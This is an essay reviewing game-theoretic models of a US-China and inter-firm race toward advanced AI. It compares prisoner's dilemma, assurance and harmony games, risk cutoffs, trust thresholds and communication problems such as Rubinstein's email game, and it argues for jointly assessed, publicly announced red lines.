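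The assurance position also appears in legal and policy writing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier*, they argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues more cautiously that a moratorium serves a state's own interest under specific conditions. It treats whether those conditions now hold as a separate question.

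### How much danger is enough

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives one such condition. It begins with nuclear weapons, where building them and using them can be different games. If an arsenal costs 1 to build and lets a state take 2 from an unarmed rival, then R = 0, T = 1, P = −1 and S = −2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. For a nuclear attack on a state that can retaliate, the post uses R = 0, T = −2, P = −4 and S = −5. This is an assurance game, because a state would rather strike if it expects an attack, to weaken the blow, but would rather not if it expects peace.

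The post accepts, for the sake of argument, Hunter Ash's point that building AGI is like firing a weapon, but draws the opposite conclusion, because building AGI could then also destroy the state that builds it.

The model needs three quantities:

- W, the value of winning the race with a system that stays under control
- D, the cost to each party if the winner loses control, which the post calls "doom"
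- *q*, the chance that the winner loses control

If neither party builds, each gets 0, so R = 0. A party that crosses alone wins W with probability 1 − *q* and loses D with probability *q*:

T = (1 − *q*)W − *q*D

Crossing alone is worse than joint restraint when T is below 0, which means that *q*D is greater than (1 − *q*)W. Rearranging gives the cutoff:

*q* > W / (W + D)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), the cutoff is 10 percent, and the game is an assurance game when the chance of doom is higher than that. If doom is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1 percent. The cutoff is as high as 50 percent only if doom is no worse than winning is good, whereas Ash had claimed that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

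The table below sets W at 10 and D at 90. It uses the post's assumptions that losing to a rival's controlled system is as bad as winning is good (−10) and that each side has an even chance of winning if both race.

| Chance of doom | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | Borderline |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | Assurance game |

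The cutoff compares R with T, so it does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, which is what supporters of racing usually stress. When both parties comply, nobody loses a race, and a party that crosses alone has no competitor to lose to. The harm from losing affects only P and S, the payoffs when the rival crosses. Suppose the chance of doom is 20 percent and losing is as bad as doom, with a payoff of −90. P falls to −50 and S to −90, but R and T are still 0 and −10, so the game is still an assurance game.

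Yet the harm from losing does affect how much the parties must trust each other. When that harm is 10, a party should comply if it is more than 44 percent confident that its rival will. When the harm is 90, it has to be more than 80 percent confident. Ash's fear of losing therefore can't turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can lead two parties in an assurance game to race.

The cutoff matches the upper limit of Tan's "suicide region", apart from the cost of deployment. It also depends on the payoff for joint restraint, which the post sets at 0. If restraint brings each party a gain G, of the kind Babic and Wong describe, the cutoff falls to (W − G) / (W + D). With D = 9W, a gain half as large as the prize would lower the cutoff from 10 percent to 5. If a pause instead harms the parties by delaying new medicines or economic growth, G is negative and the cutoff rises.

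A further assumption is that the first system decides the outcome. If the loser's system could also escape control and cause doom, joining a race would add to a party's own danger. If the risk were high enough, complying would be best even when the rival crossed the red line, making this a harmony game. Models with unequal parties, or with a race that continues after the first breakthrough, give different cutoffs.

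### Do leaders have these payoffs?

The figures of 9 and 99 are illustrations, and nobody has measured how leaders weigh doom against victory. One reader of the post objected that winning might be as good as doom would be bad, since the winner could use resources far beyond the Earth. If W equals D, the cutoff is 50 percent, and if W is four times D, it is 80 percent. The same reader doubted that real decision-makers reason this way, because most people would find even a modest chance of killing everyone too high. That is plausible for governments that care mainly about survival, but less so for anyone who believes that AI will bring almost unlimited benefits.

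Aschenbrenner similarly objects that if governments understand AI well enough to fear it, they will also understand that military and economic predominance is at stake. In the table's terms, W would rise along with *q*. If W went from 10 to 30 while D stayed at 90, the cutoff would rise from 10 to 25 percent.

Katzke and Futerman give the best reply, arguing that the features that would make superintelligence so valuable also make it harder to control. If AI improves quickly enough to give one state a decisive advantage, the chance of losing control is high. If it improves slowly enough for people to keep control, rivals can probably keep up, and winning is worth less. In both cases *T* is lower than Aschenbrenner suggests. This answers the claim that higher stakes must restore the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not prove that the danger is above the cutoff, because neither Katzke and Futerman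 nor Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum estimate *q*.

A leader may also gain things that a country does not. The reader who raised the first objection pointed out that, for an individual, rapid progress in AI could make the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. An ageing leader who expects to die soon without superintelligence has less to lose from doom and more to gain from winning. The post's author answered that most government leaders don't take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might. The reader expected leaders to start thinking about life extension at about the same time as extinction. The objection still stands, and the danger of concentrated power strengthens it, because the person who decides to cross a red line may also be the one who would control the result. A government could restrain a company head with such motives through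 domestic law, but then the restraint would not be self-enforcing.

Leaders also have to believe in the danger, because *q* in the model is the chance the decision-maker assigns to it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that many of them do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said the chance is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

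These statements are weaker evidence than the post suggests. An estimate of exactly 10 percent is at the cutoff between the two games if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and "not zero" is consistent with either game. The statements also come from company heads, while a treaty would depend on governments. According to the post, Xi Jinping referred to loss of control in a recent speech, but outsiders can't easily tell what this meant. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. That is evidence of attention, but not of how large either president thinks the danger is. And as Jervis warned, leaders cannot bind their successors, who may see the danger differently.

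Two governments that both fear AI may fear different systems. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the United States and China each see the other as the problem. T depends on the chance that a country would lose control of its own system. With W at 10 and D at 90, a government that puts this chance at 5 percent for itself and 30 percent for its rival is still in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its warnings about the danger are sincere.

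## How the level of risk decides which game is played

Despite its title, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* implies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below the cutoff. Two governments can therefore face different games over the same technology because they disagree about the danger. People who argue about which game "the AI race" is may be arguing about the size of the risk.

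The post also mentions a third game, deadlock, in which both sides would rather race than pause together. This happens when losing is less bad than winning is good and the chance of doom is small enough. For example, if winning is worth 10, losing −5 and doom −90, the game is deadlock when the chance of doom is below about 2.7 percent. If one side is more likely to win, that side may prefer racing to a joint pause even when the other does not.

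Three more detailed models develop the idea that the game changes with the risk. All three descend from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues describes that model as leading either to caution or to a race. The 2016 model has no assurance game, partly because catastrophe in it is never worse than being subordinated to the winner. In the newer models, catastrophe can be much worse than defeat.

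### What a head start is worth

Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon built the simplest of the three for the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. AGI arrives whatever they choose, and exactly one of them gets it first. The model needs four quantities:

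- A, the value of getting AGI first
- B, the value of getting it second
- x, the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates (less than one half)
- c, the cost to each country if either of them accelerates

If the two make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. Treating the baseline pace as compliance, the payoffs are:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
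- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

A country that accelerates while the other complies raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − x. The value of that head start, *h*, is the increase in its chance multiplied by the difference between the prizes:

*h* = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

*T* = *R* + *h* − *c*, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *h* is greater than *c* and an assurance game if *c* is greater than *h*. Suppose that first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4, and a cautious country has a 30 percent chance of finishing first against a racer. Then *h* is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2.

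| Cost of acceleration (c) | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7.2 | 6 | 4.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 7 | 6.2 | 5 | 3.8 | Assurance game |

Changing the prizes can have the same effect as changing the danger. If the loser got 7 instead of 4, *h* would fall to 0.6, and the game would be an assurance game even with a cost of 1.

However large the shared danger is, it gives a country no reason to comply when its rival is accelerating. P is always greater than S by *h*, because the rival has already exposed both countries to the danger. The danger therefore cancels out, as it does in Tan's model, but here only when the rival is accelerating.

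The cancellation depends on the assumption that one country accelerating is as dangerous as two, which the RAND report lists among the assumptions that later work could change. If one country racing instead lowers each country's payoff by 2, and two racing lowers it by 4, P falls to 3 while S stays at 3.8. Complying is then best whatever the other country does, so the game is a harmony game.

### Repeated choices and a one-time prize

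Countries choose their pace repeatedly, and repetition can support cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. The usual device is a *grim trigger*, a strategy of complying until the other side crosses the line and then crossing forever. Take the dilemma with R = 3, T = 4 and P = 2, and suppose each round has an even chance of being the last. Against a grim trigger, a party that complies throughout can expect two rounds at 3, or 6 in total. If it crosses at once, it gets 4 now and can expect one more round at 2, also 6 in total. If another round is any more likely than that, complying gives the higher expected total.

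The threat fails if both parties know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a crossing in that round, so both cross. Because both will cross in the last round regardless, the threat can't deter a crossing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

AGI creates a related difficulty because it can be developed first only once. In RAND's repeated version, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and its arrival ends the game. To isolate the effect of the threat, suppose that a country earns the same amount before AGI arrives whichever pace it chooses. If *a* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, a country that accelerates first and then faces a rival that accelerates forever can expect:

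R − c + *ah*

With c = 1, this comes to 6 + 1.2*a*, against 7 for continued compliance. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, crossing is worth 6.12, so the threat works and the countries can escape the dilemma. At 90 percent, crossing is worth 7.08, and the threat fails because AGI will probably arrive before the rival can respond. The threat stops working when the chance exceeds about 83 percent. If the danger is smaller, with c = 0.2, it fails above 17 percent.

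In this model, the chance that AGI arrives is the same in every round, but the report acknowledges that it may grow as knowledge accumulates. Threats would then weaken as AGI came closer. If both countries could foresee when threats would stop working, an agreement might begin to unravel before then, as it does when everyone knows which round is the last.

When AGI is far off, the income earned before it arrives matters more. Suppose that each country picks one pace and keeps it, and that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. On average, nine rounds pass before AGI arrives. If a country that accelerates alone earns an extra 0.1 in each of them, it gains 0.9. With c = 2, R exceeded T by only 0.8, so this gain turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. A government may fear AGI and still find that, for now, the ordinary profits from faster development outweigh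 that fear.

### Unequal rivals and four possible worlds

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would each find it in their interest to pause the development of superintelligence. They call the state with the greater capability the frontrunner and the other the laggard. Besides the gap between the two, their model uses four quantities:

- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser gets as much as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
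- C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1
- *s*, the chance that a state which wins by racing avoids catastrophe, set at 0.85
- *σ*, technological uncertainty, which determines how much a lead or extra speed improves the odds of winning

A state that pauses can still win, and it wins safely. Racing gives a state a boost *b* = (1 − *s*)/*σ* relative to a paused rival. Let *ℓ* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. It pauses in response to a rival that pauses if:

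C > W(1 − e^−*b*)*ℓ* / (1 − *s*) − 1

It pauses even when the rival races if:

C > *s*W(e^*b* − 1)*ℓ* / (1 − *s*) − 1

For equal rivals, *ℓ* is 0.5. With W = 1, *s* = 0.85 and *σ* = 0.1, the boost is 1.5, and the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9.

| Cost of uncontrolled AI (C) | R | T | P | S | Game | World in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma | Preemption |
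| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Assurance game | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony game | Safe Harmony |

The RAND model has no equivalent of Safe Harmony, because a country that complies in that model does not reduce the danger. Here, a paused state might still beat its racing rival, in which case the world avoids the 15 percent risk.

The thresholds depend on the other assumptions. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value, so that W is 0.7, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves the odds of winning less. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so *σ* represents uncertainty about who will win, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

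The threshold of 1.6 is surprisingly low. At a 15 percent chance of doom, the LessWrong post's formula requires doom to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Most of the difference comes from the value assigned to joint restraint. In the post, joint restraint is worth 0. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it is worth 0.5 to each state, because the states still compete for superintelligence during the pause, but do so safely.

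A red line that forbids superintelligence altogether would be harder to sustain than their pause. If a complying state never builds the system and the other numbers for equal rivals stay the same, R falls to 0 and the cutoff between the dilemma and the assurance game rises from 1.6 to 5.7, the same value as in the post. If C is below about 2.8, the states would prefer a mutual race to mutual compliance. The Safe Harmony region disappears, because a state that complies alone lets its rival win and still faces the full 15 percent risk.

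The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when one rival is far enough ahead of the other. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. Once C exceeds about 1.4, the frontrunner will pause even if the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely. The laggard will keep racing until C exceeds about 3.6, so between these values the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

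The laggard's incentive to race is clearest at C = 2. If both sides pause, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning. Racing alone raises that chance to 38 percent and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21, despite the risk of catastrophe. When the laggard races, the frontrunner expects a payoff of 0.51 by pausing and 0.45 by racing too. Its pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 6 percent, but the frontrunner would be much better off if the laggard also paused.

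The laggard races exactly when it expects the frontrunner to pause, so reassurance can't solve this problem. Getting the laggard to pause requires a penalty for racing or a better reason to accept second place. At C = 2, guaranteeing the loser half the value of superintelligence would be enough. This guarantee resembles Tan's windfall clause and has the same weakness.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the government safety institutes founded since. This is reasonable evidence that concern has spread, but not that any government's estimate of C has passed a threshold.

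The 15 percent risk from racing is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, but note that median forecasts for outright extinction are often around 5 percent. At 5 percent, the dilemma between equal rivals would last until C reached about 2.9 instead of 1.6.

### Capability against a moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the danger depends on how far capability is ahead of safety, rather than on the decision to race, as in the two models above. Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can occur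 at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

*Pacing* means advancing at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does, with *α* larger than *β*. The *hazard* is the rate at which disaster strikes, given that it hasn't struck yet. Since the hazard can rise as capability moves further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with an *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount. Two cutoffs separate three cases:

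- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms that start level on the threshold can't keep pacing, and racing is an equilibrium.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so an effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. The unit of time is arbitrary, so this doesn't mean a 90 percent risk each year. At the discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use in this example, joint pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of a firm's initial profit, and joint racing is worth 0.345. Both firms prefer joint pacing, but either outcome can last.

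The model looks more familiar if each firm has to choose one speed for good. With a constant hazard above the threshold, the same profit formula gives these payoffs for pacing (comply) and racing (cross):

| Hazard | R | T | P | S | Game with fixed speeds | Equilibria when firms can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.417 | 0.294 | Deadlock | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing or pacing |
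| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Assurance game | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.9, a firm would gain by racing if its rival kept pacing regardless, so pacing can last only because the rival will notice and respond. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing if both firms prefer it to a joint race and the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. The threat to race is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races, but it works less well if firms can hide their progress for a time. Above the upper cutoff, the firms don't need the threat, because a firm wouldn't gain by racing alone even if its rival never responded.

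In the assurance game, joint racing is still an equilibrium when speeds are fixed, but not when firms can adjust their speed, because one of them may get ahead. If a firm with a small lead stands exactly on the safety threshold and paces, nobody is above the threshold until the follower catches up. This brings a period of complete safety even if the follower never slows down. Above the upper cutoff, that safety is worth the lost lead, so racing in every situation can't be an equilibrium. At 0.9 it isn't quite worth it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader gets 0.340 by pacing until the follower catches up and then racing, compared with 0.345 by racing at once.

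Faster safety progress favours pacing. It raises the speed at which a firm can advance without any risk, so pacing means giving up less growth. It also makes racing less dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh show that the first effect is at least as large as the second. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and safety progress of 0.05, the cutoffs are 0.95 and 1.9, and the firms race. Raising safety progress to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. However, when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, even safety progress close to the maximum speed of development doesn't always rule out a race.

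### When stopping is final

Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied firms that can stop but never restart. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the hazard grows as the technology advances. Under these assumptions, the race ends by a definite point in every equilibrium.

The proof works backwards from the case where one firm has stopped and the other is still racing. Eventually the hazard becomes so high that the remaining firm would rather stop than extend its lead over a rival whose technology is frozen. The rival can foresee this, so if both firms are still racing at that point, either can stop knowing that the other will follow immediately. Neither firm therefore continues beyond it.

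Firms still go further than they would like. With the simplest profit formula, they stop when the hazard reaches *α*, although both would do better if they stopped together at *α* − *β*. If *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, they keep racing while the hazard rises from 1 to 2, because if one firm stopped in that range, its rival would continue.

When safety hardly advances, the middle band in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also runs from about 1 to about 2, yet firms in that band can restrain themselves because a firm that stops can later restart. A firm that has stopped for good can't threaten to resume, so at moderate risk its rival keeps going. At high risk, though, a permanent stop reassures the rival that the firm won't race again. A red line that a state could never reverse might therefore help with the most dangerous systems but hinder agreement on moderately dangerous ones.

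The optimistic result also requires firms to detect each other's stops quickly enough, without seriously doubting that their rival is rational. If either condition fails, an endless race can be an equilibrium again.

### Where the models disagree

In all three main models, restraint becomes easier as the danger rises, but the models differ on what happens when the danger is very high. Much of this disagreement comes from their different assumptions about restraint by one party alone.

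| Model | Effect of complying alone | Outcome at very high risk |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | The full danger remains | Assurance game, so a race is still possible |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals | The danger falls, because the cautious party may win | Both pause |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A leader can hold back the frontier for a time | Racing is not an equilibrium |

RAND's assumption fits a danger that any single violator can cause, such as an AI system that escapes control and spreads. Roussel and colleagues' assumption fits a contest that only the first system can decide. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits firms that can see who is ahead and adjust.

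Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are less hopeful that high risk will lead firms to hold back. In their model, firms race even at an expected loss. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explains in UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the research that a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The same reasoning makes P greater than S in the RAND model. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that stops keeps earning profits from the technology it already has, so restraint is worth more to it.

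Yet Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to caution. Gan (2026) is more doubtful in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model of three AI laboratories, if one slows down slightly, the others don't change their speed. They would speed up if the prize were smaller, and even if the first laboratory slows down a lot, they slow down only partway.

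In Gan's model, laboratories race even though racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule setting the best single pace for all would stretch the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and speeding up improves its odds of winning the commercial prize, so it accepts another month's delay only if that would lower the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to justify the same delay. A voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would fail because each laboratory would gain by going a little faster.

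Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of commercial competition so that the laboratories race at the assumed speed. The model therefore explains how a race at such odds could be rational, but it doesn't show that real laboratories would race. Each laboratory in the model also chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research and can't respond when a rival speeds up, so it can't make the threats that sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's middle band.

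Gan also differs from Fudenberg and Koh on the effect of safety work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progress raises the speed at which firms can advance without risk. In Gan's model, safety research makes every speed less dangerous but none entirely safe, so laboratories can use some of the improvement to go faster. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but the laboratories would offset part of the gain by racing faster.

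The number of competitors also matters. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two laboratories to 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more firms make the race riskier because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Roussel and colleagues expect that additional states would leave less room for a stable pause. Results for two parties may therefore overstate the prospects for an agreement that has to bind several companies or governments.

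The choices available to the parties may matter as much as their number. In the RAND model and in Roussel and colleagues', a party either races or holds back, so anyone who crosses the line takes on the whole extra risk. In Gan's model, a laboratory can cross by a small amount, which improves its odds of winning and adds little danger, most of which falls on others. Roussel and colleagues report that they found the Trust world partly because they replaced a sliding scale of safety with a choice between two policies. A ban on a definite act, such as releasing a system that can copy itself without permission, resembles such a choice more than a limit on the pace of research does. But a developer can also approach a forbidden ability gradually, and if no single step adds much danger, fear of catastrophe gives it little reason to stop at the line.

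## Whether a shared wish to avoid catastrophe is enough

Even if the danger is great enough to create an assurance game, it is still an equilibrium for both parties to cross the red line, so whether a party should comply depends on how much it trusts the other to comply. The assurance games proposed for AI require very different amounts of trust.

### How much trust compliance takes

Suppose a party thinks its rival will comply with probability *p*. It can then expect:

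- *p*R + (1 − *p*)S from complying
- *p*T + (1 − *p*)P from crossing

Complying is better when *p*(R − T) is greater than (1 − *p*)(P − S), which gives the trust threshold:

*p* > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

R − T is the cost of mistrusting a rival that would have complied, and P − S is the cost of trusting a rival that crosses. In the assurance game from the first section, these costs are 1 and 2, so a party should comply only if it is more than two-thirds confident in the other. The same formula gives a threshold for each of the other assurance games:

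| Assurance game | R − T | P − S | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, hazard of 1.2, fixed speeds | 0.030 | 0.074 | 72% |
| First section's table | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| RAND, cost of acceleration of 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 60% |
| LessWrong post, 20% chance of doom | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman, payoff table | 8 | 1 | 11% |

Joint crossing is risk-dominant when the threshold is above one half, as it is in the first three rows. If a party has no idea what its rival will do, and so assumes a 50% chance that the rival will comply, it should cross in those three games and comply in the others.

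In RAND's model, R − T is *c* − *h* and P − S is *h*, where *c* is the shared cost of acceleration and *h* is the value of a head start. The threshold is therefore *h*/*c*. Joint restraint becomes an equilibrium once *c* exceeds *h*, but complying is the safer choice only once *c* exceeds 2*h*. If *h* is 1.2 and *c* is between 1.2 and 2.4, two countries could sustain restraint if they trusted each other, but would race if they were unsure what the other would do. Roussel and colleagues' model of equal rivals has a similar range, where the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is between about 1.6 and 2.9 times the value of a safe win.

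People who argue that danger turns the race into an assurance game usually stop once they have shown that R is greater than T, so they overlook this band.

### When one violator is enough

If a single crossing can cause the catastrophe, each party has to trust all the others. Suppose eleven developers accept a red line, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of complying. The chance that all ten of a developer's rivals comply is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. That is below the two-thirds required in the first section's game, even though each developer is very reliable. With twenty rivals, the chance falls to 36 percent.

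Each of ten rivals would have to be about 96 percent reliable for the chance that all of them comply to reach two-thirds. Katzke and Futerman's stricter example, in which a state needs to be 90 percent confident, would require about 99 percent reliability from each. The calculation is too pessimistic if the developers' choices are correlated, for instance because they all obey the same government. It also matters less for a red line that one violator can cross without doing much harm to everyone else.

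Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied a game with this weakest-link structure in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chose a level of effort, and everyone's payoff depended on the lowest level anyone chose. Everyone would do best if all the players chose the highest level, but a player who did so lost out if even one other person chose less. According to the summary in Charness (1998), *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, small groups with fixed membership settled on the best equilibrium, while large groups failed to. An agreement between two governments may therefore be much easier to sustain than one among a dozen companies, even if every party has assurance-game preferences.

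### When each side makes its own estimate of the danger

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) found that a small doubt about the payoffs can lead even well-informed parties, such as two governments with good intelligence, to behave as if the other were equally likely to make either choice. They studied *global games*, in which the parties don't know the exact payoffs and each receives its own slightly inaccurate estimate of them. They proved that, in games with two parties and two choices, the parties must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors in these estimates shrink towards zero.

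Suppose, for example, that crossing a red line is worth 0 whatever the other party does, joint compliance is worth *v*, and complying alone is worth *v* − 1. Crossing is always best if *v* is below 0, and complying is always best if *v* is above 1. Between 0 and 1, the parties are in an assurance game, and each does better by complying only if the probability that the other will comply is above 1 − *v*.

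Suppose a government estimates *v* at just above 0. It should comply only if it is almost certain that its rival will. But the rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there is a good chance that the rival puts *v* below 0 and will cross. The government therefore crosses too. A government with a slightly higher estimate can work this out, and it crosses because its rival may have an estimate just above 0. The same reasoning extends to higher and higher estimates. Similar reasoning works downwards from governments that put *v* above 1, which comply whatever their rivals do. The two chains of reasoning meet at one half, where each government thinks its rival is equally likely to comply or cross. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the same cutoff for a game in which two people decide whether to invest.

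In RAND's model, only the upward chain works. It rules out compliance for any estimate of *c* below 2.4, even though joint restraint would be an equilibrium from 1.2 if both countries knew the true figure. Above 2.4, restraint is possible but not certain. The downward chain would have to start from a cost high enough to make a country comply even when its rival races, and no cost in the model is that high.

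*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, extended the result to any number of parties and choices. A single outcome again survives as the errors vanish, but with more parties or choices, which outcome survives may depend on the details of those errors.

A public red line could help here if it came with a joint assessment of the danger. When both governments work from the same published estimate, neither has to worry that the other has privately reached a slightly lower one, so the upward chain never starts. Both governments complying and both crossing are then possible outcomes again, and an agreement can help them choose between the two. RAND similarly recommends that the United States and China share information until their understanding of the risks is common knowledge. Secret briefings that persuaded each government separately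 would be less useful, even if equally accurate.

### Messages that might not arrive

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published a related puzzle, the *electronic mail game*, in 1989. In a version about red lines, the danger from a new kind of AI system may be mild or severe. If it is mild, each party does best by crossing the line, whatever the other does. If it is severe, the parties are in the first section's assurance game, and each needs to be two-thirds confident that the other will comply. Only A learns how severe the danger is. If it is severe, A's computer automatically sends a message to B, B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

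Suppose A has sent its first message and received no reply. Either A's message was lost, which had a 1 percent chance, or it arrived and B's reply was lost, which had a 0.99 percent chance. It is therefore slightly more likely than not that B never heard from A. In that case, B assumes the danger is mild and crosses. A cannot be two-thirds confident that B will not cross, so A crosses as well.

If B received the message and replied but got no confirmation, B's reply was probably lost. If it was, A is in the position just described and will cross the red line. B therefore crosses too. The reasoning is the same after ten messages or a hundred. By then, each party knows that the danger is severe and knows that the other knows, but this chain of knowledge always ends somewhere, so they never have common knowledge and never comply.

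The puzzle depends on the trust threshold. In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, where 11 percent confidence is enough, A could comply after a single unanswered message. People also seldom follow a chain of reasoning through so many steps, but governments still have to ask whether a rival received a warning, believed it, and knows that they believe it too.

More meetings don't necessarily solve the problem. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of Rubinstein's game, finds that several players who meet publicly can still fail to coordinate if they never all meet together. Talks between the United States and China and a separate declaration by 21 other countries could have this weakness, because neither brings all the countries together.

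An announcement to everyone at once works better. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* introduces a mediator who informs both players directly, instead of leaving one to inform the other. If each of the mediator's messages has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, a party that receives one can be 99 percent confident that the other party did too, which is well above two-thirds, so both can comply. The paper concludes that coordination depends less on how long the chain of knowledge is than on how the parties communicate. A red line that all the parties adopt in the same room would have this advantage over one that they agree to by sending messages between capitals.

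### Promises that carry no information

Even when all parties know that everyone heard the same announcement, they may not know that everyone will act on it. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that in many assurance games, a promise to comply is not evidence that a party will comply. In his example, the payoffs are R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. Whether a party intends to comply or to cross, it wants the other to comply, because that raises its own payoff from 0 to 9 if it complies and from 7 to 8 if it crosses. It would make the same promise either way, so the promise "conveys no information about what the players will do".

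The objection applies whenever T is above P, meaning that a party that races is better off if its rival holds back. This is true of every assurance game in the table of trust thresholds. A government that planned to cross a red line would therefore have good reason to campaign for that line.

The economist Joseph Farrell replied that the order of decisions matters. If a party decides what to do before making its promise, Aumann is right. But if it promises first and expects the other to believe it, it has a reason to keep its word, because complying gets it 9 instead of 8. Farrell and Matthew Rabin later wrote that they saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would help anyway.

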